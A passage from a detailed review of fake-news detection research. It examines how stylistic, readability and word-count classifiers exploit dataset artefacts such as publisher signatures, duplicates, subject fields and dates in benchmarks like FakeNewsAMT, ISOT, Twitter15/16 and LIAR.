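N-grams did poorly on FakeNewsAMT, as expected if the workers kept the topic and the names. The dataset also passes a later test for giveaway keywords. Readability features beat n-grams by 16 points, far more than chance would explain, since the sampling error is about ±4 points. On Celebrity, the sampling error is over ±6 points, so punctuation's three-point lead over n-grams could easily be chance. Using all the features on FakeNewsAMT was less accurate than using readability alone, probably because 2,131 columns are a lot for the 384 articles in each training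 round.

Two volunteers also read every article and judged whether it was fake. On FakeNewsAMT they got 71% and 70% right, compared with 74% for the classifier with all features. On Celebrity they got 80% and 77% right, compared with 73% for the classifier. They had come across fewer than 5% of the stories before. They agreed with each other on only 70% of the FakeNewsAMT articles and 73% of the Celebrity articles, and with just two readers the comparison is rough.

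The 2018 conference version of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' paper gives the best accuracy as 76% instead of 78%. Saikh, De and colleagues (2020), in *A Deep Learning Approach for Automatic Detection of Fake News*, report its accuracies as 74% on FakeNewsAMT and 76% on Celebrity, which by then had 500 articles. The 74% matches the preprint's score for all features together, so the extra Celebrity articles probably account for most of the revision. If 76% is the best result of any feature set, the readability features no longer reach 78% in the conference version.

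Accuracy fell sharply when Pérez-Rosas and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other:

| Trained on | Tested on | LIWC | Readability | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity | FakeNewsAMT | 60% | 61% | 56% |
| FakeNewsAMT | Celebrity | 61% | 51% | 51% |

In the second row, the readability classifier and the classifier with all features labeled almost every celebrity article real. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues suggest that deception takes different linguistic forms in different kinds of news. A simpler explanation is that celebrity articles are several times as long as the excerpts in FakeNewsAMT, so any weight learned for a count of characters or syllables can push all of them to the same side of the threshold. LIWC values are mostly percentages, which do not grow with length, and the LIWC classifier assigned both labels about equally often. Ratios are therefore probably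 better than counts for classifying articles of varying length.

The revised paper's classifier didn't do much better across datasets. Gautam and Jerripothula (2020) report in *SGG* that its accuracy was 65% when trained on Celebrity and tested on FakeNewsAMT, and 52% in the other direction. Saikh and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features with ELMo, a neural network that represents each word in its context. This raised accuracy to 83% and 79% within the datasets, but only to 68.5% and 54.3% across them.

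### Journalists and crowd workers

Crowd workers wrote all the fake articles in FakeNewsAMT and none of the real ones, so the readability features could be detecting either falsehood or the difference between writing by amateurs and by professional journalists.

Readability did no better than guessing on Celebrity, which favours the second explanation. Entertainment reporters and tabloid writers wrote both the real and the fake articles there, and if invention made people write more simply, the effect should still appear. The classifier may have picked up differences like the one in the Nintendo pair, where the real article averages 22 words per sentence and the invented one 15. That gap adds nearly three grades to the real article's Flesch-Kincaid score. Not every pair can differ this much, since excerpts of both kinds average about five sentences.

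Pérez-Rosas and colleagues also trained classifiers on five of FakeNewsAMT's six topics and tested them on the sixth. With readability features, accuracy was 91% on politics, 90% on technology and 84% on education, but only 61% on entertainment, 53% on business and 51% on sports. On business and sports, the readability classifier labelled most articles fake, including most of the real ones. Real articles on these two topics are presumably easier or harder to read than those on the other topics, so a threshold learned from the other topics doesn't suit them. With LIWC features, accuracy varied much less, from 62% to 76%.

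Gautam and Jerripothula found an even larger gap between the two datasets using Grammarly, a commercial proofreading program. They fed 19 of its measurements to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees. It reached 96% accuracy on FakeNewsAMT and 63% on Celebrity. They had assumed that people who spread fake news write poor English, and the FakeNewsAMT result seems to support this assumption.

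However, one of the 19 measurements is a plagiarism score, which Grammarly computes by comparing the text with billions of web pages. In the two examples that Gautam and Jerripothula print, the real article scores 90 and the fake one 0. Any real excerpt in FakeNewsAMT is likely to match the page it came from, while the fake articles were invented by workers and appear nowhere else on the web. The score therefore probably leaks the label in FakeNewsAMT. This leakage would explain most of the 96% accuracy, but Gautam and Jerripothula don't report the accuracy without the plagiarism score, so we can't confirm this. The score would not separate real from fake articles in Celebrity, where both kinds had already appeared online. In real use, a false story copied from site to site would score as high as a true one.

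Lying may still affect style in FakeNewsAMT. To separate the two explanations, the dataset would need accurate versions of the reports written by the same paid workers, and it has none. Either way, a high score on it is weak evidence that a classifier can detect falsehood. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023) cites an F1 of 99% on FakeNewsAMT for RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, against 82% on Celebrity, and a drop of 40% in tests across datasets. The dataset is still used. *MisSpans* (2026), for example, builds on it to mark which passages of a fake article are false.

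The LIWC results also fit poorly with the research on lying. Newman and colleagues found that liars say "I" less often, but in Celebrity the fake articles use "I" more. They also found more negative emotion in lies, whereas the fake articles in both of Pérez-Rosas and colleagues' datasets have more positive words. (The preprint calls these differences significant at p < 0.5, presumably a misprint for 0.05.) The real articles in both datasets do contain more words to do with reasoning, which agrees with the theory. But a feature can't serve as a general sign of deception if it is more common in fake articles in one dataset and in real articles in another.

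### Hyperpartisan style and false stories

Potthast and colleagues had better data for separating style from truth, because journalists had checked each of their 1,627 articles individually and the same publishers supplied both accurate and false ones. They described each article by n-grams of characters, stop words and parts of speech, ten readability scores, word categories from an older dictionary, the General Inquirer, and features specific to news, such as the share of quoted words and the number of paragraphs. They dropped n-grams that occurred in fewer than 10% of the articles. They trained a random forest on articles from six publishers and tested it on articles from the other three, in rotation, so it could not score well by recognising a publisher from its training data.

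For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on ordinary word counts, which mostly reflect topic. The table gives F1 for the class named first in each row. The last column gives the F1 from assigning every article to that class.

| Task | Style | Topic words | Same label for every article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperpartisan or mainstream | 78% | 74% | 66% |
| Satire or real news | 81% | 76% | 67% |
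| Fake or real, among hyperpartisan articles | 46% | 46% | 56% |

The satire test used Rubin and colleagues' articles. For the fake news test, Potthast and colleagues left out the mainstream publishers, which had published only eight of the 299 fake articles. If they had been included, a classifier could have scored well by detecting hyperpartisanship alone. Within the hyperpartisan articles, the style-based classifiers did worse than labelling every article fake. The 46% comes from using separate classifiers for left-wing and right-wing articles, while a single classifier for both reached 41%. Accuracy was 55% with either approach, compared with 61% for labelling every article real.

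When Potthast and colleagues used the classifier to separate left-wing, right-wing and mainstream articles, it labelled two thirds of the left-wing articles it got wrong as right-wing. They suspected that the two extremes have a similar writing style, and tested this by training a classifier on only right-wing and mainstream articles, then applying it to left-wing ones. It labelled 74% of them right-wing. In the reverse test, it labelled 66% of the right-wing articles left-wing. With topic words as features, the figures were 68% and 48%, so shared subjects may explain part of the first result but hardly the second.

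They checked the finding with Unmasking, a method that Koppel, Schler and Bonchek-Dokow introduced in 2007 to decide whether two long texts have the same author. The original method works as follows:

1. Cut each text into chunks of at least 500 words and count the 250 most frequent words in every chunk.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell one text's chunks from the other's, and record its accuracy.
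3. Remove the features that helped the classifier most, retrain it and record the accuracy again. Repeat this several times.
4. Look at how quickly accuracy falls.

If the same person wrote both texts, only a few words usually separate them, perhaps because one is a novel and the other an essay, and accuracy collapses once those words are removed. Different authors differ in many small habits, so removing a few features lowers accuracy less. Potthast and colleagues compared sets of 100 whole articles instead of cutting texts into pieces. Accuracy fell fastest for left against right, which again indicates that their styles are closer to each other than to the mainstream. When they applied the method to fake, real and satirical news, accuracy fell faster for fake against real than for either against satire, so the style of fake news resembled that of real news more than it resembled that of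 satire.

These results make sense if style depends mainly on the writer, the audience and the editing. These stay much the same across an outlet's articles, whereas accuracy varies from story to story. A partisan writer who reports a real speech and later repeats an unfounded rumour will probably write both in the same style, and may believe both. A language model that writes both true and false articles will probably also use the same style for both. Style can therefore predict falsehood only to the extent that some kinds of outlet publish more of it.

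Detecting hyperpartisan style helps find fake news in this corpus, but not much. The style classifier recognised 89% of the hyperpartisan articles and wrongly flagged 38% of the mainstream ones. If it flags accurate and false hyperpartisan articles equally often, as the failed fake news test suggests, it would catch about 262 of the 299 fake articles and flag about 714 real ones. About 27% of the flagged articles would be fake, compared with 19% of the corpus. Potthast and colleagues propose such a classifier as a first filter that directs human fact-checkers to likely sources of fake news. It could be useful for that purpose, but nobody should use it to remove articles automatically.

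Their conclusion that style-based fake news detection "simply does not work in general" is too broad for the test they ran. Only 87 of the fake articles were mostly false, and the other 212 mixed true and false. Under the journalists' guidelines, even a largely accurate article with a false headline counted as mixed, and analysing its body text could not reveal the problem. Wholly invented stories from sites that publish nothing else might be easier to recognise, though a classifier for those could again be recognising the sites.

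### Four features and seven outlets

Horne and Adalı (2017) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *This Just In*. They found that fake news resembles satire more than real news: its text is simpler and more repetitive, and it puts more of its content in the headline. Later results from unmasking, on different articles, suggested the opposite. Horne and Adalı's classifier used only four features of the body: the number of nouns, the number of words, the number of quotations and the type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total. It reached 71% accuracy for fake against real news and 91% for satire against real news. Using only features of the headline raised accuracy for fake against real news to 78%.

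Potthast and colleagues object that the two datasets behind these figures contain only about 70 articles each, that the labels depend on where an article appeared, and that the classifier may have learned to tell websites apart. They add that a writer could easily manipulate four such features. Another problem is that the type-token ratio falls as texts get longer. A 13-word sentence may repeat no words, but a 700-word article has to reuse "the" and "of" many times. Where fake articles are shorter, their ratio will be higher whatever their style.

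The same doubt applies to *Predictive linguistic cues for fake news* (Aneja, Aneja and Kumaraguru, 2022), which lists unique words among its best features. The researchers found that these make up 60–100% of a fake article and 20–80% of a real one. In their largest balanced dataset, all the real articles came from the Guardian and the fake ones from 244 websites that a browser extension had flagged. Another of their datasets originally recorded whether a headline agreed with the article beneath it. They relabelled the pairs that agree as real and all others as fake, so a classifier trained on it learns to recognise mismatched headlines. The scores on the two datasets therefore measure different things, and it is unclear whether either measures truth.

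*Truth of Varying Shades* (Rashkin, Choi and colleagues, 2017) compared newswire reports with articles from seven unreliable outlets that publish satire, hoaxes or propaganda. According to Aneja and colleagues' summary, swear words, "you", "I" and superlatives were more common in the unreliable articles, while numbers and references to money were more common in the newswire. Swear words and second-person pronouns were each about seven times as frequent in the unreliable articles, and number words were less than half as frequent. Newswire agencies have rules against swearing and addressing the reader, so how often these words appear may depend more on editorial policy than on whether the writer is honest.

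Rashkin and colleagues then tested how much of this carries over to other outlets. They trained a linear classifier to sort articles into trusted news, satire, hoaxes and propaganda, using n-grams of up to three words. Its F1 was 91% on new articles from the outlets in the training set, but 65% on articles from other outlets. Guessing would give about 26%, so the classifier had learned something about the four genres, but much of the 91% came from patterns specific to the outlets it was trained on.

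### Joining style features to neural models

A transformer's input includes punctuation and pronouns, so it can learn many of these measures by itself. Several recent papers add them anyway. Singh and colleagues did so in the simplest way for posts about COVID-19, by appending 18 standardised LIWC values to the numbers a transformer produces for each post. For BERT, this increases the total from 768 numbers to 786. A small neural network then uses them to classify the post.

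Classifiers using only the 18 values had error rates between 18% and 23%. Eleven transformers without them had error rates between 2.1% and 3.4%. Adding the values lowered the error of all eleven, by a relative 11.8% on average, and the best model went from 2.11% to 1.81%. The gain is small in absolute terms, since the average error fell from about 3.1% to 2.7%, or about eight posts in a test set of 2,140, the size that fits the published rates. The improvement is probably real for these posts because it appeared in every model over five runs each. However, all the models shared one test set, so the eleven results are not independent confirmations.

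Singh and colleagues also argue that linguistic knowledge makes a model less dependent on its training data, but they tested on only one dataset. Most of its fake items come from social media, and many of its real ones come from official sources such as the World Health Organization. The most useful single measure was the share of words about feeling. A rule that labelled a post fake when this share was below a cut-off had an error of 28%. One would expect the opposite pattern if fake news were more emotional. The way public health agencies write could explain the result, without any link to whether a post is true.

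Jain, Gopalani and colleagues (2025), in *Dac-Fake*, combined about eighty linguistic features with word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words based on the words that appear near them. They report accuracies of 97.88%, 96.05% and 97.32% on three news datasets with ten-fold cross-validation. Unless each publisher's articles are kept in a single fold, these measures of style give the classifier more ways to recognise outlets from its training set.

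## Finding out what a 99% classifier has learned: the ISOT corpus

Fairly simple models can get perfect scores on ISOT. Ali, Ghaleb and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensemble Fake News Detection Model Using Sequential Deep Learning Technique*, reported 100% accuracy from small neural networks using the TF-IDF values of words and bigrams. Their comparison table also lists 100% for a random forest by Hakak and colleagues, which used 26 features, including average word and sentence length and statistics on the people, organisations and dates mentioned. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, gives an F1 of 1.000 for both logistic regression and a linear SVM on 20,000 ISOT articles, which left no room for a transformer to do better. (Nearly all of Haroon's scores for linear models end in a zero, which suggests rounding to two places, so 1.000 may mean anything from 0.995 up.) Blackledge and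 Atapour-Abarghouei's simple models scored somewhat lower, from 93.9% accuracy for naive Bayes to 97.7% for logistic regression.

The two systems that score 100% on ISOT score only 51% and 44% on LIAR, which has six labels. Ali and colleagues say ISOT is easier because it has only two labels and its articles are long, but other results count against both explanations. When they trained six yes-or-no classifiers on LIAR, one per label, the average accuracy was 75%. Answering "no" every time would average 83%, because each statement has exactly one of the six labels. Long articles aren't needed for a high score on ISOT either, since Verma's logistic regression got an F1 of 92.7% from the headlines alone.

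Haroon's explanation is that the models recognise publishers. Verma's audit examines this in much more detail. Most papers compare models on a fixed dataset, but Verma kept one model, a logistic regression on unigrams and bigrams, and changed the data. A linear model suits this because its weights are readable and repeated runs give identical results, so random variation in training can't explain a change in the score.

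Verma works alone, so it matters that others can easily check the results. The code is public, and all the experiments with linear models take about twelve minutes on one processor. Verma also ran the program with randomly shuffled labels to test whether the program itself was leaking the answers. The ROC-AUC was 0.497, about what guessing gives, so it was not.

### Three leaks

Verma found three things in ISOT that reveal the labels: the subject field, the name Reuters and duplicate articles. The table gives the logistic regression's F1 on random test sets.

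| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no text | 100% |
| Headline and body | 99.35% |
| Headline and body, without duplicates | 98.65% |
| Headline and body, without the name Reuters | 98.86% |
| Headline and body, without either | 98.14% |

Every ISOT article has a subject field. Real articles have "politicsNews" or "worldnews", and fake ones have "News", "politics", "left-news", "Government News", "US_News" or "Middle-east". The two lists don't overlap, so a model that received only this field, with a vocabulary of nine words, got every test article right. If an experiment includes the subject among its features, its score doesn't show how well the text alone can be classified. The publication date also leaks the label, though less completely, since 2,926 fake articles, about one in eight, fall outside the period that the real ones cover.

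People who work with the dataset can easily miss this. Wu and Ye (2023), in *FakeSwarm*, concluded that the subject was useless for telling fake from real because they thought the two classes had overlapping categories. The topics "politics" and "politicsNews" do overlap, but a program treats them as different strings. In *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection*, Siwek, Stankowski and Stodolski (2026) include a table that also lists both real-news subjects under fake news, with the same counts, so its fake articles add up to 44,898, the size of the whole corpus, instead of 23,481.

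The second leak is in the text. A Reuters article usually opens with a dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -", and the tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A rule that labels an article real if it contains the tag, and fake otherwise, would have an F1 of about 99.6% on the whole corpus. That is slightly better than the 99.35% from logistic regression, whose features included the word Reuters and tens of thousands of other terms. The penalty on large weights presumably kept the model from relying on one term as heavily as the rule does.

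Verma deleted the datelines and every other mention of Reuters. Wu and Ye had noticed the same pattern, removed the source from each text, and still got an F1 above 97% with a different set of features. Others leave the name in. Siwek and colleagues, who use ISOT to compare methods of showing which words influenced a neural network, display one article that consists of Donald Trump's tweets and a notice that Reuters "has not edited the statements or confirmed their accuracy". ISOT labels the article real because it labels everything from Reuters as real.

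Duplicates are the third leak. Verma counted 6,251 duplicate article bodies, 6,026 of them among the fake articles. A random split puts copies of the same article in both the training and test sets. In Verma's first split, 1,739 of the 8,978 test articles (19.4%) also occurred word for word in the training set, so a model could classify them correctly by memorizing them. The true overlap is probably larger, because Verma looked only for exact copies of the cleaned text and would have missed lightly edited ones. Even the 98.14% may therefore be slightly too high.

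Verma attributes the fall from 99.35% to 98.14% to removing all three leaks, but the 99.35% run already left out the subject field, so the 1.21-point drop reflects only the other two. Those two are worth removing, since the gap to a perfect score almost triples, from 0.65 to 1.86 points. But 98% is still far too high for a program that cannot look anything up. On the same cleaned data, Verma's best linear model, a passive-aggressive classifier (one that changes its weights only when an example's margin is too small), reached 99.05%, with 68 mistakes on 7,766 articles. Most of what makes ISOT easy must therefore be elsewhere in the text.

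### Probing what remains

Verma ran three experiments to test whether the remaining accuracy came from a few more giveaway words, which a careful builder could also find and delete, or from evidence spread through the text.

One experiment varied the features, including the n-gram lengths, vocabulary sizes and stop words compared earlier. F1 varied by at most 0.62 points across all nine settings, so evidently many different sets of words carry the same information. This is the weakest of the experiments, because all nine settings use TF-IDF values of words with the same classifier, so they would probably give similar results on most datasets with long texts.

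Another varied the amount of training data:

| Training articles | F1 |
|---|---|
| 135 | 68.0% |
| 271 | 87.0% |
| 543 | 93.3% |
| 1,358 | 93.7% |
| 2,717 | 95.8% |
| 6,794 | 97.1% |
| 13,588 | 97.7% |
| 27,177 | 98.1% |

Trained on 135 articles, the model barely beats a program that labels everything fake, which would have an F1 of 63%. With 543 articles, or 2% of the training set, it is within five points of its final score. On FakeNewsAMT, where the fake and real articles cover the same stories, n-grams reached only 62% accuracy after training on 384 articles, though some of the difference is because those texts are about a third as long as ISOT's. Verma argues that tasks requiring real inference do not usually level off after a few hundred examples. That seems right, but plenty of legitimate tasks do level off that early, such as separating sports reports from political ones. The curve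 shows that ISOT's two classes are easy to tell apart, but not what distinguishes them.

In the third experiment, Verma ranked all single words by the size of their weights, removed the top-ranked words and every bigram containing them from the vocabulary, and retrained the model.

| Words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% |
| 10 | 97.6% |
| 50 | 96.6% |
| 100 | 96.0% |
| 500 | 93.8% |
| 1,000 | 92.6% |

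The model is still 92.6% accurate without its 1,000 most predictive words. Unmasking, the authorship test that Potthast and colleagues borrowed, works in much the same way, and a slow fall in accuracy suggests different authors. Verma's figures are therefore what one would expect if the two halves of ISOT simply came from different newsrooms.

A single prediction can still depend on a few words. Siwek and colleagues found that deleting about five of the most influential words from an article was enough, on average, to reverse the prediction of a convolutional network, a neural network that responds to short word sequences. But they did not retrain the network after the deletions, so it could not adjust. Verma retrained the model after each deletion, so it could learn to rely on other predictive words, and some always remained.

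### What the strongest words have in common

The twenty words with the largest weights include four weekday names (Tuesday to Friday) and seven words about politics or places: "america", "gop", "hillary", "minister", "obama", "republican" and "washington". The other nine are "featured", "getty", "image", "just", "like", "read", "said", "video" and "watch".

"Said" and the weekday names count as signs of a real article. So does "factbox", a heading that Reuters puts on background summaries. These words reflect how a news agency writes. It attributes statements and gives the day they were made, as in "the minister said on Tuesday". The strongest signs of a fake article are "video", "watch", "featured image" and "getty images". These come from the layout of web pages, where posts have an embedded video and a credit line under the main picture. Whoever collected the articles presumably copied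 this text along with the story.

The classifier would therefore tend to label a false report in agency style, with attributed quotes and weekdays, as real, and an accurate blog post with a picture credit as fake. "Said" is easier to defend as a feature than "getty", since naming a source is part of careful reporting and someone who invents a story may not bother. But quoting an invented source is easy, and real people say false things, as the Trump tweets in the Reuters article show.

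Verma attributes the remaining accuracy to editorial style, but some of it must also come from topic. Nearly half of the real articles are world news, while the fake ones are mostly about American politics, so a word like "minister" probably helps because few American politicians have that title. Names such as "obama" and "hillary" may help in a similar way. The distinction matters little when judging a published score, since neither style nor topic makes a story true. It matters more when repairing the dataset, because matching the topics of the real and fake articles would still leave the differences in style.

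Deleting suspicious words one at a time will not repair ISOT either. Verma removed only one agency's name and says the result is not a clean version of the corpus. The deletion experiment suggests that no reasonable list of banned words would produce a clean version.

### Why the labels cannot separate truth from publisher

ISOT labels every Reuters article real and every other article fake. A classifier that had only learned to recognise Reuters articles would therefore get every article right, and one that had learned to detect false claims could do no better.

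If a rule about truth and a rule about newsroom habits both classify every labelled article correctly, the data give no reason to prefer the rule about truth, and the model will learn whichever is easier. Newsroom habits are easier to learn because word counts are enough to recognise them, while checking a claim requires knowledge of the world. Verma calls this an identifiability problem, meaning that both rules fit the data and no analysis of the data can show which is correct. More articles of the same kind or a larger model would therefore not help, and the transformer that Verma tested had the same problem.

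The labels probably favour the publisher rule over the truth rule. Verma's argument assumes that both rules fit the labels perfectly, which requires every article from the flagged sites to be false, and nobody checked that. Ahmed took the fake articles in the first version of the corpus from a Kaggle collection, whose compiler had gathered them from unreliable websites that PolitiFact was working with Facebook to stamp out. Such sites may well publish some accurate stories. Training would penalise a classifier for correctly recognising those stories as accurate, which would push it away from the truth rule and towards the publisher rule.

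Verma states the problem in terms of mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s)

Here y is the label, s is the publisher's signature, H(y) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand, and H(y | s) is the uncertainty that remains once the signature is known. In the cleaned ISOT corpus, 46.1% of the articles are fake, so H(y) is 0.996 bits, almost that of a coin toss. Knowing the publisher removes all of this uncertainty, so if the signature reveals the publisher, I(s; y) is as high as it can be. In the BuzzFeed-Webis corpus, where journalists rated each article, the uncertainty about the label is 0.70 bits, and knowing whether the publisher is hyperpartisan or mainstream removes 0.20 bits, a little under a third. A model trained on ISOT therefore learns to treat the publisher as conclusive evidence,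 although it is only a moderate clue among individually checked articles.

Verma measured these results on one corpus, so the numbers apply only to that corpus. The argument applies to any dataset whose two classes come from separate publishers, though a dataset with hundreds of outlets on each side might behave differently from one with a single news agency on the real side. The obvious check is to train the same kind of classifier to predict the publisher instead of the label. This can't be done with ISOT, which does not record where each fake article came from, but other researchers have tried it on other datasets, with mixed results.

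*Detecting Satire in the News with Machine Learning* (2018) describes a linear classifier that made 53 mistakes on 12,774 articles, 882 of them satirical. The study also trained a second classifier to identify the publisher, and concluded that recognising publishers helps the first one detect satire. *Yesterday's News* (2024) tested misinformation detectors on data from many publishers and found that models were poor at identifying an article's publisher. Their F1 was 14% when publishers were weighted by their number of articles, and 4% when all publishers counted equally. The models predicted the misinformation labels much better, so recognising individual publishers cannot fully explain their performance. However, the study also found that models overfitted to particular publishers, and that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar data was smaller when the training set had more diverse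 publishers.

Variety therefore seems to help, but it doesn't show what the models rely on. Unreliable sites may share features, such as picture credits or informal language, that identify them as a group even when a model can't distinguish individual sites. With publisher-level labels, a rule based on those shared features can still fit the data as well as one based on truth.

To break the link between publisher and label, a dataset needs true and false articles from the same publisher. A model that relied on the publisher's style would then get one or the other wrong, and training would penalise it. Verma suggests collecting articles that an outlet later retracted or corrected, or pairing true and false articles from the same outlet on the same topic. But corrected articles often contain honest mistakes confined to a sentence or two, so they are a poor substitute for invented stories, and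 a correction notice left in the text would also leak the label.

The articles from the six hyperpartisan outlets in BuzzFeed-Webis provide what Verma asks for on a small scale, and Potthast and colleagues' classifiers failed on them. Those articles are also a harder test for other reasons, because they mix true and false claims and are fewer than ISOT's. Still, classifiers trained on ISOT have reached 99% without having to pass a similar test.

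## Screening other benchmarks for giveaway words, dates and unanswerable items

Thibault and colleagues devised three tests that are quicker than a close audit like Verma's of ISOT, and ran them on several dozen datasets. Two of the tests give a classifier so little information (a few common words, or just a date) that it should do no better than guessing. If it does much better, the dataset probably contains artefacts. The third checks whether the items contain enough information for anyone to judge them.

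### Forty common words

For the keyword test, Thibault and colleagues take the 40 most frequent words in a dataset, excluding stop words, and train a random forest on those words alone. They report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false items. Guessing "true" and "false" at random, as often as each occurs in the dataset, gives about 50%.

The table lists 19 of the datasets and also gives their date test results. A dash means the date test was not run, usually because the dataset has no dates.

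| Dataset | Texts | 40 words | Date only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BanFakeNews | Bangla articles | 91.8% | 98.3% |
| ISOT | Articles | 91.8% | 87.7% |
| TI-CNN | Articles | 89.1% | 78.1% |
| IFND | Claims | 82.2% | – |
| MM-COVID | Claims | 77.1% | – |
| BenjaminPoliticalNews | Articles | 72.2% | – |
| TruthSeeker2023 | Tweets | 66.8% | – |
| Twitter16 | Tweets | 66.4% | 95.9% |
| Celebrity | Articles | 64.0% | – |
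| Twitter15 | Tweets | 62.2% | 85.6% |
| CT-FAN | Articles | 62.2% | – |
| CoAID | Claims | 60.9% | 48.3% |
| FibVID | Claims | 53.3% | 62.2% |
| FA-KES | Articles | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| LIAR-New | Claims | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| FakeNewsAMT | Articles | 45.7% | – |
| Rumors | Claims | 45.6% | 74.2% |
| FEVER | Claims | 41.3% | – |
| LIAR | Claims | 39.5% | – |

Thibault and colleagues ran the keyword test on 26 collections of short texts and eight of articles, and flagged six of each, listed in the first twelve rows of the table. They give no exact cut-off, but every dataset they flagged scored above 60% and every dataset they cleared scored below 54%. The flag on Celebrity is less certain than most because the dataset has only 500 articles, and a score from a test on part of them could easily be five points off.

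TruthSeeker2023 shows how such a pattern arises. According to the University of New Brunswick's *TruthSeeker 2023* (2023), its builders took 700 real and 700 fake news items from PolitiFact, wrote search keywords for each by hand, and collected the matching tweets. Crowd workers then judged whether each tweet agreed with the news item. The dataset has more than 180,000 labelled tweets, or about 130 per item, so a handful of false stories about one politician can produce thousands of false tweets containing that politician's name.

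Of the tweets that mention Biden, 10,620 are labelled false and 44 true. All 2,584 that mention Harris are labelled false. Only "Trump" appears often under both labels, with 63% of those tweets labelled true. Tweets with "pfizer" or "michigan" are consistently labelled false, and tweets with "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labelled true. A classifier trained on this data would probably label a tweet false because it mentions Harris, even if it only gives the correct date of one of her speeches.

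In IFND, the word "fact" occurs in 9,367 false items and 17 true ones, and "viral" in 2,812 false and 59 true. Presumably many of the false items are headlines from fact-checking sites, such as "Fact check: viral photo is old". If so, the text contains the verdict, and a classifier only has to detect that someone has already debunked the story.

Passing this screen is weaker evidence than failing it, especially for short texts. The forest's 39.5% on LIAR is worse than guessing and is what a program would get by labelling every statement true (the average of an F1 of 79% for the true statements and zero for the false ones). Its scores on FEVER, a large set of claims that people wrote by altering Wikipedia sentences, and on two other datasets that passed also match the result of always choosing the more common label. The forest evidently learned nothing useful from these datasets. But LIAR's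 statements are so short that many probably contain none of the 40 words on the list, whereas an ISOT article will contain several. The screen could also miss rarer giveaway words.

The test also can't detect artefacts in punctuation, length or sentence structure. FakeNewsAMT passes with 45.7%, although its real and fake articles differ clearly in readability.

### Dates and tweet IDs

The date test works the same way, except that the forest receives only the publication date, as a number of days, or the first three digits of a tweet's ID. The idea comes from *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021). Twitter generates each ID from the time of posting, so for tweets from those years the first three digits give the date to within about three days.

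On Twitter15, a classifier using only the three digits that indicate a tweet's posting week reached a macro F1 of 80%, although the week should be almost no help in deciding whether a tweet is true. Guessing among the dataset's four labels (true, false, unverified and non-rumour) gives 25%. BERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the text of the tweets, got 78% and 82%. On Twitter16, the digits did about as well as the leading system, which scored 92% using a network that linked tweets, words and users.

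A text classifier never receives the ID, but it can often infer the date from the topics people were discussing. Neither dataset has a true tweet containing "Clinton" or "Trump", names that mostly point to the 2016 election campaign. A high score on the date test shows only that the date could help a model, and how much it helps depends on how many words in the texts hint at the date.

*Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) traces the problem to how the datasets' builders collected the tweets. According to *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media* (2025), they took keywords from the end of each Snopes story's web address, adjusted them by hand and searched Twitter. They gave every tweet they kept the label of its story. Twitter15's 1,490 tweets cover only 298 stories. The largest, the death of the actor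 Paul Walker, has 80 tweets, all labelled true, and 78 contain his name. In Twitter16, one false tweet about Steve Jobs appears 12 times word for word and five more times with small changes, so the word "steve" becomes a sign of falsehood.

Labelling by story also mislabels some tweets. Snopes had rated a claim about the crash of flight MH17 false because of a fabricated image. The search for tweets about the story also found one linking to a genuine Reuters photograph, and Twitter15 labels that tweet false too. To balance the classes, the builders added tweets from earlier collections and from news organisations' accounts, so a tweet's source also predicts its label. When Wu and Hooi kept all tweets about a story on the same side of the train-test split, the best accuracy on Twitter16 fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. Researchers were still using both datasets in 2025.

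Thibault and colleagues also found clear date problems in BanFakeNews, ISOT, TI-CNN, Rumors and MediaEval. They are less consistent about FibVID and two other datasets that scored about 62%. They mark all three as failures in their summary table, but in the text they describe results on the remaining datasets as little better than chance. They did not study FakeNewsNet, but Pelrine and colleagues tested the tweets that accompany its articles. Using only two digits of the tweet ID, they scored 77% on the political part and 66% on the entertainment part, compared with 50% for guessing.

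To remove the date signal, Pelrine and colleagues suggest keeping the fake items, which are usually harder to find, and replacing the real items with others from the same days as the fake ones. The duplicates would remain, and the word "steve" would still indicate that a tweet is false.

### The words with the largest weights

Zhou and colleagues trained a logistic regression on all the words in a dataset's headlines, rather than using a crude forty-word list, and looked at the largest weights. In FakeNewsNet, the top five words for unreliable news were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and "jennifer". For reliable news they were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards". Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the fact-checkers' choice of stories, since a site like GossipCop mostly checks sensational headlines about celebrities. "Season" and "awards" may well come from the E! Online articles.

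The headline words alone gave an accuracy of about 78%, while BERT, which also received the article, reached 81%. Zhou and colleagues treat a small gap like this, together with unreasonable top words, as a warning that a dataset is biased. The gap is hard to interpret here because about 75% of FakeNewsNet's articles are real. If the experiment kept those proportions, calling every article real would score 75%, and the word model would have gained only about three points over that baseline and BERT about six. The celebrity names are still a bad sign, but they don't help a classifier much.

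The evidence is stronger for Fakeddit, a collection of Reddit posts. On the two-label task, a logistic regression on word counts scored 86.91%, while the published BERT-based model scored 86.44%. The top word for real posts was "psbattle", a tag that opens the titles in a forum for photo-editing contests. The top words for fake posts included "colorized", common in a forum for joke captions on historical photographs, and "mrw", short for "my reaction when". Fakeddit labels posts by forum, so a classifier can predict the label by recognising which forum a post came from.

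### LIAR, where nothing works well

LIAR has none of these obvious giveaways, and scores on it are low. Hasan, Roy and Nafis (2025), in *Generalization Gaps in Political Fake News Detection*, trained nine kinds of classifier on its statements, without the speaker's name or other context. A linear SVM on word counts was the most accurate with the labels merged into two, at 62.4%, about six points better than giving every statement the more common label.

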